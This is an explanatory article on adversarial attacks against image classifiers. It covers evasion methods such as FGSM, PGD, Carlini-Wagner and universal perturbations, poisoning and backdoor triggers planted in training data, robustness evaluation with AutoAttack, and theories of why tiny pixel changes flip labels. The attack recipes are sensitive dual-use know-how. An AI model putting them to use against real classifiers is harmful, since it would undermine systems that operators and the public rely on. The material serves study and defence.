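# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers: perturbed inputs, poisoned training data and how a model comes to mislabel objects

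## Image classifiers, and the two points where a bad input can do harm

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture, choosing from a fixed list of classes. Nearly all of them are now neural networks, which learn to do this from large collections of labelled photographs. An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make a classifier return the wrong name. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters a picture that goes into a finished classifier. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example: a person still recognises the object, but the classifier gives it another name. In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the pictures before the classifier learns from them, which leaves the finished program with a fault that the attacker planned.

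### From pixels to a label

A picture enters a classifier as a list of numbers. A large share of the experiments on adversarial attacks use CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Krizhevsky, one of its three makers, writes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* that it holds 60,000 colour images, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. The catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, lists each image as a 32 × 32 × 3 array of eight-bit values. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, so an image is 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other standard collection, has more than 14 million photographs, and most experiments use the list of 1,000 classes from its annual contest. Networks often take an ImageNet photograph at 224 by 224 pixels, or about 150,000 numbers.

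These numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the results and applies some simple bend to the sums, such as replacing every negative value with zero. AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of 2012, has 60 million weights. The last layer puts out one score zᵢ for each class i, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

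pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog. Softmax takes the exponentials of these scores, 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each by their sum, 11.11, to give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier returns the class with the largest probability, here cat. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so an attacker who wants the answer "dog" only needs to raise the dog score above the cat score, even if the picture does not otherwise resemble a dog.

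### What training changes

A new network starts with random weights and gives useless answers. Training improves the weights using a loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gave the correct class y. If the photograph above shows a cat, the loss is about 0.41. If it shows a dog, the loss is 1.41.

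The training program then works out the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, that is, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It applies the chain rule from the last layer backwards (hence the name backpropagation) and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η ∇_w L

Here η is the step size. The program repeats this for batch after batch of training images, many thousands of times. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, describes the process as minimising an objective ℒ(D, w) over the weights w, where D is the training data. Anyone who can change D can therefore change the final weights. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, and the classifier uses them to label each picture without changing them.

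### Two gradients of one loss

The loss depends on the pixels as well as on the weights, so it has a gradient with respect to each. A network with a single layer shows the difference best. Its score for class i is zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ: multiply each pixel value in x by the matching weight of that class, sum the products, and add a constant. Write yᵢ = 1 for the class on the label and yᵢ = 0 for every other class. Then

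∂L/∂wᵢ = (pᵢ − yᵢ) x  (with respect to the weights)

∂L/∂x = Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ) wᵢ  (with respect to the pixels)

The weight gradient is a multiple of the picture, so a training step adds a faint copy of the picture to the weights of the labelled class and subtracts copies from the weights of the other classes. If the picture has a yellow square in one corner and the label "ship", a trace of that square goes into the ship weights, whatever else the picture shows. After enough such pictures, the square alone can raise the ship score, and the model has learned a false rule from poisoned training data.

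The pixel gradient is a mixture of weights. For each of the 3,072 values, it gives the direction of change that would raise the loss on this one picture. An attacker who adds a small multiple of this gradient to the picture raises the loss and often changes the predicted label. The calculation uses the weights without changing them. In a deep network, both gradients are harder to interpret, but backpropagation can still compute them.

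A perturbed picture can make a working classifier mistake a cat for a dog without changing any of the classifier's weights. The classifier still gives the original photograph the same label as before, so the attack doesn't "teach" it the wrong label, as people often say. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013) accordingly assume that the attacker can modify test data but not training data. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) makes the opposite assumption for poisoning, where the attacker adds training samples and leaves the test data alone.

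Some operators retrain their classifiers on data collected in use, and a perturbed picture may end up in that data. It then serves as a training image and can change what the model learns. Backdoors need both points of entry, because the attacker plants a rule through the training data and later activates it by showing the finished model a picture that contains a trigger, such as a small square.

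### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

In an untargeted attack the attacker accepts any wrong label, while in a targeted attack the attacker wants a particular one. A given success rate is harder to reach with targeted attacks, because every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses the words in this sense. Biggio and Roli instead call an attack "targeted" when it is aimed at particular samples or users, and "error-specific" when it is aimed at a chosen label. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has published its own terminology in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). An attacker who poisons the training data may want a few specific mistakes from a model that otherwise works, or may want to make the model too inaccurate to use.

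Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know: the training data, the form of the input features, the learning algorithm with its loss, and the trained weights. A white-box attacker knows all four and can compute the pixel gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only submit pictures and see the outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between, for instance knowing the architecture but not the weights. Biggio and Roli stress that even a black-box attacker knows something, such as that the inputs are pixels and that an animal classifier must have been trained on pictures of animals. Researchers run white-box tests even on systems whose weights outsiders are unlikely to obtain, because they want to test the worst case.

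An attacker's access is separate from their knowledge. An evader needs to control only the image at test time. For poisoning, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) observe in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that an attacker usually cannot get into an existing training database but may be able to supply new data, as when security firms collect malware samples from public repositories. In their attack, the attacker also chooses the new sample's label. Someone who posts photographs online for others to gather and label controls the images but not the labels, while a dishonest annotator controls only the labels.

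### The size of a change, and the score of an attack

The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the pixels of an image x, so the classifier receives x + δ. With no limit on δ, the attacker could paste in a picture of something else, so experiments set a budget ε, the largest perturbation allowed under a stated norm. If four grey pixels change by +3, −4, 0 and 0, the L∞ norm of the perturbation is 4, the size of the largest single change. The L2 norm is the straight-line length, √(9 + 16) = 5. The L0 "norm", which is not strictly a norm, is the number of changed pixel values, in this case 2.

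The choice of norm matters a good deal. Here are two changes to a CIFAR-10 image, with the colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

| Change | L∞ | L2 | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift every colour value by 8/255 | 0.03 | 1.74 | 3,072 |
| Turn one black pixel white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The two changes are nearly equal in L2, but a person would have trouble noticing a shift of 8 levels in 255 and might well spot the white pixel. (Some papers count L0 in pixels, which would make the last column 1,024 and 1.) Biggio and Roli note that attackers working under an L2 or L∞ limit usually change every pixel slightly, whereas a limit on L1, the sum of the absolute changes, leads to a few large changes that look like grains of salt and pepper.

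Suppose a classifier labels 9,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and an attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255 makes it mislabel 4,500 of those. Its clean accuracy is 95%. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still labels correctly under attack, is 50%. That figure is an upper bound, since a better attack within the same budget might cause more errors. Guo and colleagues calculate the attack success rate by dividing the number of successful adversarial examples by the total number of adversarial examples. An attacker who starts only from the 9,500 correctly labeled images succeeds on 4,500 of them, or 47%, so the success rate and the robust accuracy need not add up to 100%. Biggio and Roli prefer to plot accuracy against increasing budgets, because the accuracy of the classifier with the higher clean accuracy may collapse at a smaller budget.

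The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker altered or added. Altering 500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, for example, gives a rate of 1%. For a backdoor attack, the success rate covers only images that carry the trigger, and the attacker hopes clean accuracy will not change, so that the owner suspects nothing.

### Snow, blur and sensor noise

Images can also be degraded without an attacker. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, including sensor noise, motion blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They define corruption robustness as the average share of correct labels over corruptions c, or E_c[P(f(c(x)) = y)], whereas adversarial robustness is the minimum over all perturbations within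 the budget. Corruptions such as snow do not depend on which network will process the image, but an attacker fits the perturbation to the network.

Hendrycks and Dietterich found that AlexNet mislabelled 43.5% of clean images and ResNet-50, a later and deeper network, 23.9%. On corrupted images, ResNet-50's errors averaged 77% of AlexNet's. But they found almost no progress between generations in how much performance each network lost relative to its own results on clean images. They also found that a defence against adversarial examples gave substantial stability under common perturbations even though attackers had already bypassed it, so a good score on naturally damaged images is poor evidence that a network is safe from attackers.

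A perturbation fitted to a classifier can reduce its accuracy far more than random noise can. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits whose pixel values ran from 0 to 1. The digits were hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations made for the classifier brought accuracy to zero with a distortion of about 0.06.

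### From spam filters to deep networks

In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past a filter by adding words typical of legitimate mail or disguising words typical of spam. The filters were linear, so the words to change first were those with the largest weights. For a linear classifier, those weights are the gradient with respect to the input. Many papers date research on adversarial attacks from 2014, when the work of Szegedy and colleagues became widely known. Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call that a misconception, as Biggio and Roli had before them.

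Poisoning came next, in 2012, when Biggio and colleagues attacked a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the widest margin it can find. They labeled an image of one digit as another, then changed its pixels step by step in the direction that most increased the classifier's error on held-out digits, recomputing the classifier after each step. In the runs they show, a single such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Changing the label alone raised the error much less. However, the training sets had only 100 images, so one image was about 1% of the data. The attacker also knew all the other training images, an assumption the researchers call generally unrealistic.

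Around 2013, some researchers still hoped that nonlinear classifiers would resist evasion. One group had reported that its most aggressive attack got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. That year, Biggio and colleagues published an attack that follows the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to its input, which works on both linear and nonlinear classifiers. They altered a handwritten 3 until the classifier labeled it a 7, though it barely resembled one. Adding 5 to 10 keywords to a malicious PDF was nearly always enough to evade a linear detector, and an attacker who had to build a substitute detector from 100 samples did only slightly worse.

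According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues set out to understand what deep networks had learned, and expected that changing an image's label would require visible changes to the object or its background. For an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest r such that f(x + r) = l, with every pixel still in its permitted range. They approximated the answer with L-BFGS, a standard numerical optimiser, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for the label l. The method succeeded on every image they tried, in every network. In their best-known figure, AlexNet labels a series of very different photographs "ostrich" after an average distortion of 0.0065, or less than two of the 255 steps in a colour value. They called such images "adversarial examples".

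Szegedy and colleagues also found that a perturbation made for one network could fool another. They split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on them. They took digits perturbed to fool one network and enlarged the distortion to 0.1. A network of a different shape, trained on the same half, got 98% of these digits wrong, and a network trained on the other half got 43% wrong, compared with less than 3% for random noise of the same size. At the original distortion of about 0.06, just enough to fool the first network, the error rates were only 26% and 6%.

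## How an attacker computes a perturbation from the model's gradient

An attacker who knows a classifier's weights can find a perturbation by solving an optimisation problem. The photograph x, its correct label y and the weights stay fixed, and the attacker searches for the δ that makes the loss as large as possible:

maximise L(x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and every value of x + δ between 0 and 1

Keeping the values between 0 and 1 makes the result a valid image. A deep network's loss varies irregularly over thousands of pixel values, so nobody has a practical way to find its highest value within the budget. Attackers instead start from the photograph and use the gradient with respect to its pixels to choose changes that increase the loss. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out that earlier gradient attacks were different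 ways of approximating a solution to this same problem.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

Close to x, the loss behaves almost like a straight-line function of the pixels:

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ

The attacker cannot change L(x, y), so only the sum matters. Under an L∞ budget, each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε whatever the others do. The sum is therefore largest when every δᵢ equals +ε where the gradient is positive and −ε where it is negative:

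δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A pixel value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient, because the L∞ norm depends only on the largest change. Under an L2 budget, the best δ points along the gradient itself, so more sensitive values move further. The attacker then clips any value that has left the valid range, as described in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019). The attack needs only one backpropagation pass.

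In the best-known example, FGSM changed the answer of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, from "panda" to "gibbon". The budget was 0.007, which after GoogLeNet's rescaling of the pixels matched the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A single-layer classifier then got 99.9% of the digits wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A quarter of the range from black to white would be a large change for a photograph, but the researchers defended it for MNIST because each pixel there is essentially ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty. A CIFAR-10 network got 87.15% of its images wrong at a budget of 0.1, but those images had been rescaled to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so the result isn't directly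 comparable with later ones at 8/255.

### Why random noise of the same size does so little

A linear score, z = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b, allows an exact comparison between an attack and noise. Take a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and set ε = 8/255, about 0.0314. An attacker who wants to raise the score adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each value then contributes +0.000314, and the score rises by

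3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

Now let a coin toss decide the sign of each change. Each value contributes +0.000314 or −0.000314, and most of the contributions cancel. The average shift is zero. Since the variances of independent tosses add up, the standard deviation is

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

The attack is stronger by a factor of √3,072, or about 55, even though the two perturbations have the same L∞ norm, L2 norm and number of changed values. They differ only in whether the signs of the changes match the signs of the weights.

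In the three-class example of the previous section, "cat" led "dog" by one point. An attack that raises the dog score by 0.96 almost closes that gap, whereas random noise would have to land more than 57 standard deviations from its average to close it. Stronger noise would not work either, because a typical shift of 0.96 would take changes of about 443 levels on a scale that has only 255. The attacker's advantage over random noise grows with the number of values in the image, and it reaches a factor of 388 for an ImageNet photograph, which has 150,528 values.

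Goodfellow and colleagues state the general rule that, with n inputs and weights of average size m, the worst perturbation moves the score by εmn. They also trained a digit network on images with random changes of +ε or −ε at every pixel. It still mislabelled 86.2% of FGSM examples, compared with 89.4% without such training. Researchers disagree about how far this linear account explains the failures of deep networks, but deep networks do tolerate much larger random changes than adversarial ones. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) estimates that random noise must be roughly √d times as large as the smallest adversarial change to alter a label, where d is the number of inputs. For most ImageNet pictures, the noise needs an L2 norm of about 20,000 on the 0–255 scale, compared with about 50,000 for the average picture itself.

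### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original photograph, and uses it for the whole change. Suppose that raising one pixel value increases the loss by one unit per level up to +3, and that the loss then falls at the same rate. With a budget of 8 levels, FGSM follows the positive gradient straight to +8, where the loss is two units lower than at the start. An attacker who moves 2 levels at a time and recomputes the gradient after each move alternates between +2 and +4, where the loss is two units higher than at the start.

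On ImageNet, a larger single step adds little to the error rate. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues found error rates of 63–69% under FGSM for budgets from 2 to 32 levels.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats the short step. (It climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the more accurate word.) The attacker picks a random starting point within the budget, computes the gradient there, moves every value by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign, and brings any value that has gone too far back to the limit:

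xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Π is the projection, which for an L∞ budget clips each pixel to the allowed range. If a pixel started at 100 and the budget is 8, its value has to stay between 92 and 108, so a step from 107 to 109 ends at 108. For an L2 budget, the attacker shrinks the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer. After a set number of steps, the attacker checks the label and can start again from another random point if the attack failed.

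A small experiment from 2026 shows when the extra steps pay off. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained an ordinary network on MNIST to 98.63% accuracy and attacked it with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD at equal L∞ budgets:

| Budget (scale 0–1) | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 97.7% | 97.6% |
| 0.10 | 84.6% | 75.1% |
| 0.15 | 60.2% | 32.5% |
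| 0.20 | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| 0.30 | 1.7% | 0.4% |

The two attacks do equally well at 0.02, where the straight-line approximation still holds, but at 0.15 PGD leaves barely half as many correct answers as the other attack. Across five random starts, accuracy at 0.15 stayed between 32.36% and 32.54%, so the choice of start mattered very little here.

Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at many points far apart from one another, but the final losses were nearly the same. From this, the researchers conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not find much better perturbations than PGD does, though they acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist.

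In tests from 2017, an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM at a budget of 0.3. The same tests included a CIFAR-10 network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images with correct labels. It scored 87.3% on clean images. At a budget of 8 levels, it scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps. Testing it with FGSM alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by about ten points.

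### Steering towards a chosen label

For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces the correct label with the desired label t and lowers the loss instead of raising it. The one-step version, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives it, is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, t))

PGD changes in the same way. A targeted attack may have to cross the regions of several other classes to reach the chosen one, and a single straight step rarely reaches it.

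Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, compared FGSM with an iterated version, an earlier relative of PGD, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and the Inception v3 network. For each photograph, they searched for the smallest budget at which each attack worked. Untargeted FGSM always succeeded, with an average change of 0.004 per colour value, or one level in 255. When the target label was chosen at random, FGSM succeeded on only 2% of the photographs, whatever the budget, while the iterated version succeeded on 99%, with an average change of 0.01. When the target was the hardest label they tried, the iterated version still succeeded on 98% of the photographs and FGSM on none.

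### The smallest change that works

PGD uses a budget that the attacker has fixed in advance. The attack that Carlini and Wagner designed has no budget. It looks for the smallest perturbation that produces the target label, by minimising

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

The first term is the squared length of the perturbation. The second measures how far the image still is from the target label:

f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ zᵢ − zₜ , −κ )

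The z's are the network's scores before softmax. With scores of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for frog, and "dog" as the target, the margin is 2 − 1 = 1. As the margin shrinks, f falls. Once "dog" leads by κ, f stops falling, and the optimiser can reduce the total only by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner normally used, the result is just across the boundary between cat and dog. A larger κ gives a larger perturbation and a more confident wrong answer, and other networks are more likely to misclassify the image too.

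Szegedy and colleagues had also minimised a weighted sum, but with the cross-entropy loss in place of f. Carlini and Wagner tried seven functions for this term and found that, for random targets on MNIST, cross-entropy led to perturbations about 25% longer than the margin did. Its gradient was about one millionth near the original image and one half near the adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large later, when the perturbation needed to be kept short.

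Even with the margin term, the attacker must choose c carefully. If c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the picture and the attack fails. If it is too large, the attack succeeds with a larger perturbation than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore run the attack with different values of c, using a binary search to find the smallest one that works. To keep the pixels in range, they write the altered image as x + δ = ½(tanh(v) + 1) and optimise v. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixels stay between 0 and 1 without clipping. Finally, they round the pixel values to whole colour levels. The perturbations are so small that rounding can undo them, in which case a further search adjusts one pixel value at a time.

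The attack produced the target label on every image tested from three collections: MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For random targets on ImageNet, the perturbation's average L2 norm was 0.96. Spread evenly over the 268,203 values of an Inception v3 input, that is about half a level per value on the 0-to-255 scale. An L∞ version could give an ImageNet photograph any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel. The attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though none took more than a few minutes per image.

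Finding the smallest perturbation that fools a classifier is more informative than succeeding at one fixed budget. If the attack finds one of length 0.3 for some image, the classifier can be fooled on that image at every L2 budget from 0.3 upwards, so a tester can use a list of such lengths to work out the accuracy at every budget. Each length is an upper limit, since a shorter perturbation may exist. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest perturbations to test a defence that had stopped earlier attacks, and their attack broke it. PGD takes less compute, which suits it to testing whether a classifier withstands a stated budget or to generating millions of adversarial examples for training.

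### Changing only a few pixels

An attacker may prefer to change a few pixels by a lot and leave the rest alone. The attacker can't use the gradient to minimise the number of changed pixels directly, because that number changes only in whole steps. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack, an early method by Papernot and colleagues, instead selects pixels two at a time. It uses the gradients of the class scores to estimate, for every pair of pixels, how much changing both would raise the target class's score and lower the others. It then pushes the best pair to an extreme value and repeats. An Inception v3 input has about 2³⁶ pairs to compare at each step, so Carlini and Wagner could not run the attack on that model.

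Their own sparse attack works in the opposite direction, starting with a perturbation of the whole image made with the L2 attack. It multiplies each pixel's change by the gradient at that pixel to estimate how much the pixel contributes to the wrong label, then permanently resets the pixel with the smallest contribution to its original value. It reruns the L2 attack on the remaining pixels and repeats the process until that attack fails. For random targets on MNIST, it changed an average of 16 of 784 pixels, compared with 45 to 56 for two versions of the saliency map attack. On ImageNet, it needed to change 410 of 89,401 pixels for a random target and 48 when any wrong label would do. The altered pixels were noticeable on the MNIST digits, so changing few pixels doesn't make an attack hard to see.

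### One perturbation for most images

All these attacks compute a new δ for each picture. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues asked whether a single δ could change a network's label for most pictures. Their algorithm starts with δ = 0 and goes through a set of photographs. If x + δ still gets the same label as x, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes x + δ over the nearest boundary, adds it to δ, and projects δ back into the budget. It finds the extra change with DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, steps to the nearest boundary of the linear version, and repeats until the label changes. The algorithm makes several passes through the photographs and stops when δ changes enough of the labels.

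They built each perturbation from 10,000 ImageNet training photographs and tested it on the 50,000 validation photographs, with an L∞ budget of 10 levels. The perturbations changed the label on 93.7% of the validation photographs for the network VGG-F, 93.3% for CaffeNet, 84.0% for ResNet-152, 78.9% for GoogLeNet, 78.3% for VGG-16 and 77.8% for VGG-19. These rates include label changes on photographs the network had already mislabelled, so they are not quite attack success rates. The budget is also two and a half times the 4 levels that later became usual for ImageNet. But the validation photographs were not used to compute δ, and even a perturbation built from 500 training photographs, too few to cover the 1,000 classes, changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

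At an L2 norm of 2,000, the universal perturbation changed 85% of CaffeNet's labels, compared with 10% for random vectors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then collected the smallest adversarial perturbations for many separate photographs and found that these mostly lay within a small set of shared directions. A random combination of the 100 main directions changed nearly 38% of labels on new photographs. The boundaries around different photographs therefore run partly parallel, which is why one δ can cross so many of them.

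A universal perturbation suits an attacker who has no time to compute during the attack. The attacker computes it from gradients once, in advance, and then only has to add it to each image. The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one they were computed on, changing between 39% and 74% of labels depending on the pair of networks.

### AutoAttack and the problem of weak tests

A PGD result depends on settings the tester chooses, and a poor choice makes a classifier look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traced many inflated results to the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss.

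With a fixed step, the search can jump back and forth around a peak, as in the example above, where steps of 2 levels never landed on +3. Croce and Hein's version, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of twice the budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step and continues from the best image so far if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving.

The trouble with cross-entropy is that it depends on the scale of the scores. Multiply the scores 2, 1 and 0 by 1,000. The label remains "cat", but softmax now gives "cat" a probability so close to 1 that the computer rounds the others to zero. The gradient becomes zero as well, and PGD has no direction to follow, although the picture is no harder to attack than before. Croce and Hein replace cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio ("logits" are the scores before softmax):

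DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For scores of 2, 1 and 0 with "cat" correct, the result is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5, and for 2,000, 1,000 and 0 it is −0.5 again. On 43 models with L∞ defences, the best ordinary PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Auto-PGD lowered this only to 54.00% with the same loss, but to 48.53% with the new one, so the choice of loss mattered more than the step size.

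AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation, as the Carlini–Wagner attack does.
- Square Attack, which tries random changes and looks only at the scores, without any gradient.

Each attack runs only on the images that the model still labels correctly after the earlier attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Combining the attacks helps because one may succeed where another fails. On one CIFAR-10 model, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left 89.48% of the images correctly labelled, while the targeted version left none. On another, FAB failed on every image, but Square Attack cut accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%, and the four together cut it to 18.50%.

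Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for that one the difference was within 0.03 points. The figure fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for 8 of those. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had released lost comparatively little, falling from a reported 47.04% to 44.04% at 8/255.

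These results made AutoAttack hard for designers of new defences to ignore. It also needs no tuning, so two teams that test the same model get nearly the same number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) made it the standard test for a public ranking that used L∞ budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet and grew to more than 120 entries. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) still compared a new attack with it on CIFAR-10.

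Its results are upper bounds on robust accuracy, and computing the exact value is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer. The ranking also excludes models with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, because a fixed set of attacks can't test these reliably. Croce and colleagues ask outside researchers to try attacks built for a particular defence, and they publish the lower figure when one succeeds. An additional attack lowered the robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model then ranked first from 66.58% to 66.56%.

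## Why a small change of pixels is enough to change the label

Gradient attacks can find a small perturbation that changes the label of nearly every photograph, but this does not explain why such perturbations exist. Since 2014, researchers have proposed four main explanations: nearly linear behaviour in many dimensions, faint patterns in photographs that help to predict the label, the geometry of high-dimensional space, and interference between features inside the network. They have not settled on one, and more than one could be correct.

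### Linear behaviour in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that small changes of pixels can change the label because deep networks behave too much like linear models. Researchers had earlier guessed that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity, perhaps made worse by overfitting. In a linear model, thousands of changes, each too small to notice, can add up to one large change in the score, as the calculation in the previous section showed. An 8-bit photograph discards any difference smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should ignore changes of that size. But a linear classifier responds to them if they match its weights, even when other signals in the picture are much stronger. Goodfellow and colleagues call this "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture.

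The simplest evidence in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" comes from logistic regression, a linear classifier for two classes. It told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, but an FGSM perturbation with a budget of 0.25 raised the error rate to 99%. A person looking at that perturbation would not see any connection to 3s or 7s.

Deep networks are not linear, but their designers choose parts that behave almost linearly because they are easier to train. The common ReLU unit passes positive values on unchanged. Older sigmoid units flatten out at both ends, so designers tune them to stay mostly in the nearly straight middle. A deep network could in principle resist small perturbations, because with enough units in one hidden layer it can approximate a function that stays flat around every training image and changes only in between. No linear model can do this. But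 the usual training loss does not reward this flatness, so training does not push the weights towards such a function.

The last layer of an ordinary classifier computes a linear score from the feature vector, the list of numbers produced by the earlier layers. Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, traces part of the vulnerability to this layer. In ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the feature vector makes an average angle of 66.8° with the weights of the correct class. If an attacker shifts the vector by 10% of its length along those weights, the score changes by 10% / cos 66.8°, or about 25%. An alternative last layer measures the distance from the feature vector to a central point for each class and picks the nearest. With this layer, the average angle is 74.3°, and if the vector and the central point are equally long, a shift of the same size changes the distance by at most about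 8%.

On CIFAR-10, a network with the distance-based layer kept much more of its accuracy under Auto-PGD than one with the usual layer, although neither was adversarially trained. The comparison used a single kind of attack, so it may overstate the difference. According to Wang, the distance-based layer also responds less to real differences between classes, which makes it a weaker classifier.

Linearity alone cannot explain why repeated steps help an attacker. If the loss were linear in the pixels throughout the budget, FGSM would find the best perturbation in one step and PGD would do no better. But in the MNIST test described earlier, PGD was much the stronger attack at medium budgets. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) makes this objection. It also cites Tanay and Griffin, who argued in 2016 that the boundary between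 two classes tilts until it lies close to the photographs in directions along which they hardly vary. This tilt adds almost nothing to the training error, because few training images lie far enough out in those directions to end up on the wrong side.

The linear calculation also takes the weights as given. It shows that 3,072 weights of size 0.01 make a classifier fragile, but it doesn't explain why training puts weight on patterns that people ignore.

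### Patterns that predict the label but that people don't notice

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, answer that those patterns really do help to predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

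E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees after an attacker has done the worst the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose cats have the label +1 and dogs −1. An ear-shape feature might have an average agreement of 0.6 with the label, which an attacker can lower only to 0.5. A faint texture might have an average agreement of 0.4, which the same attacker can lower to −0.5, so it points to the wrong animal. The texture is a useful, non-robust feature. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy on unaltered images, so the network uses both features.

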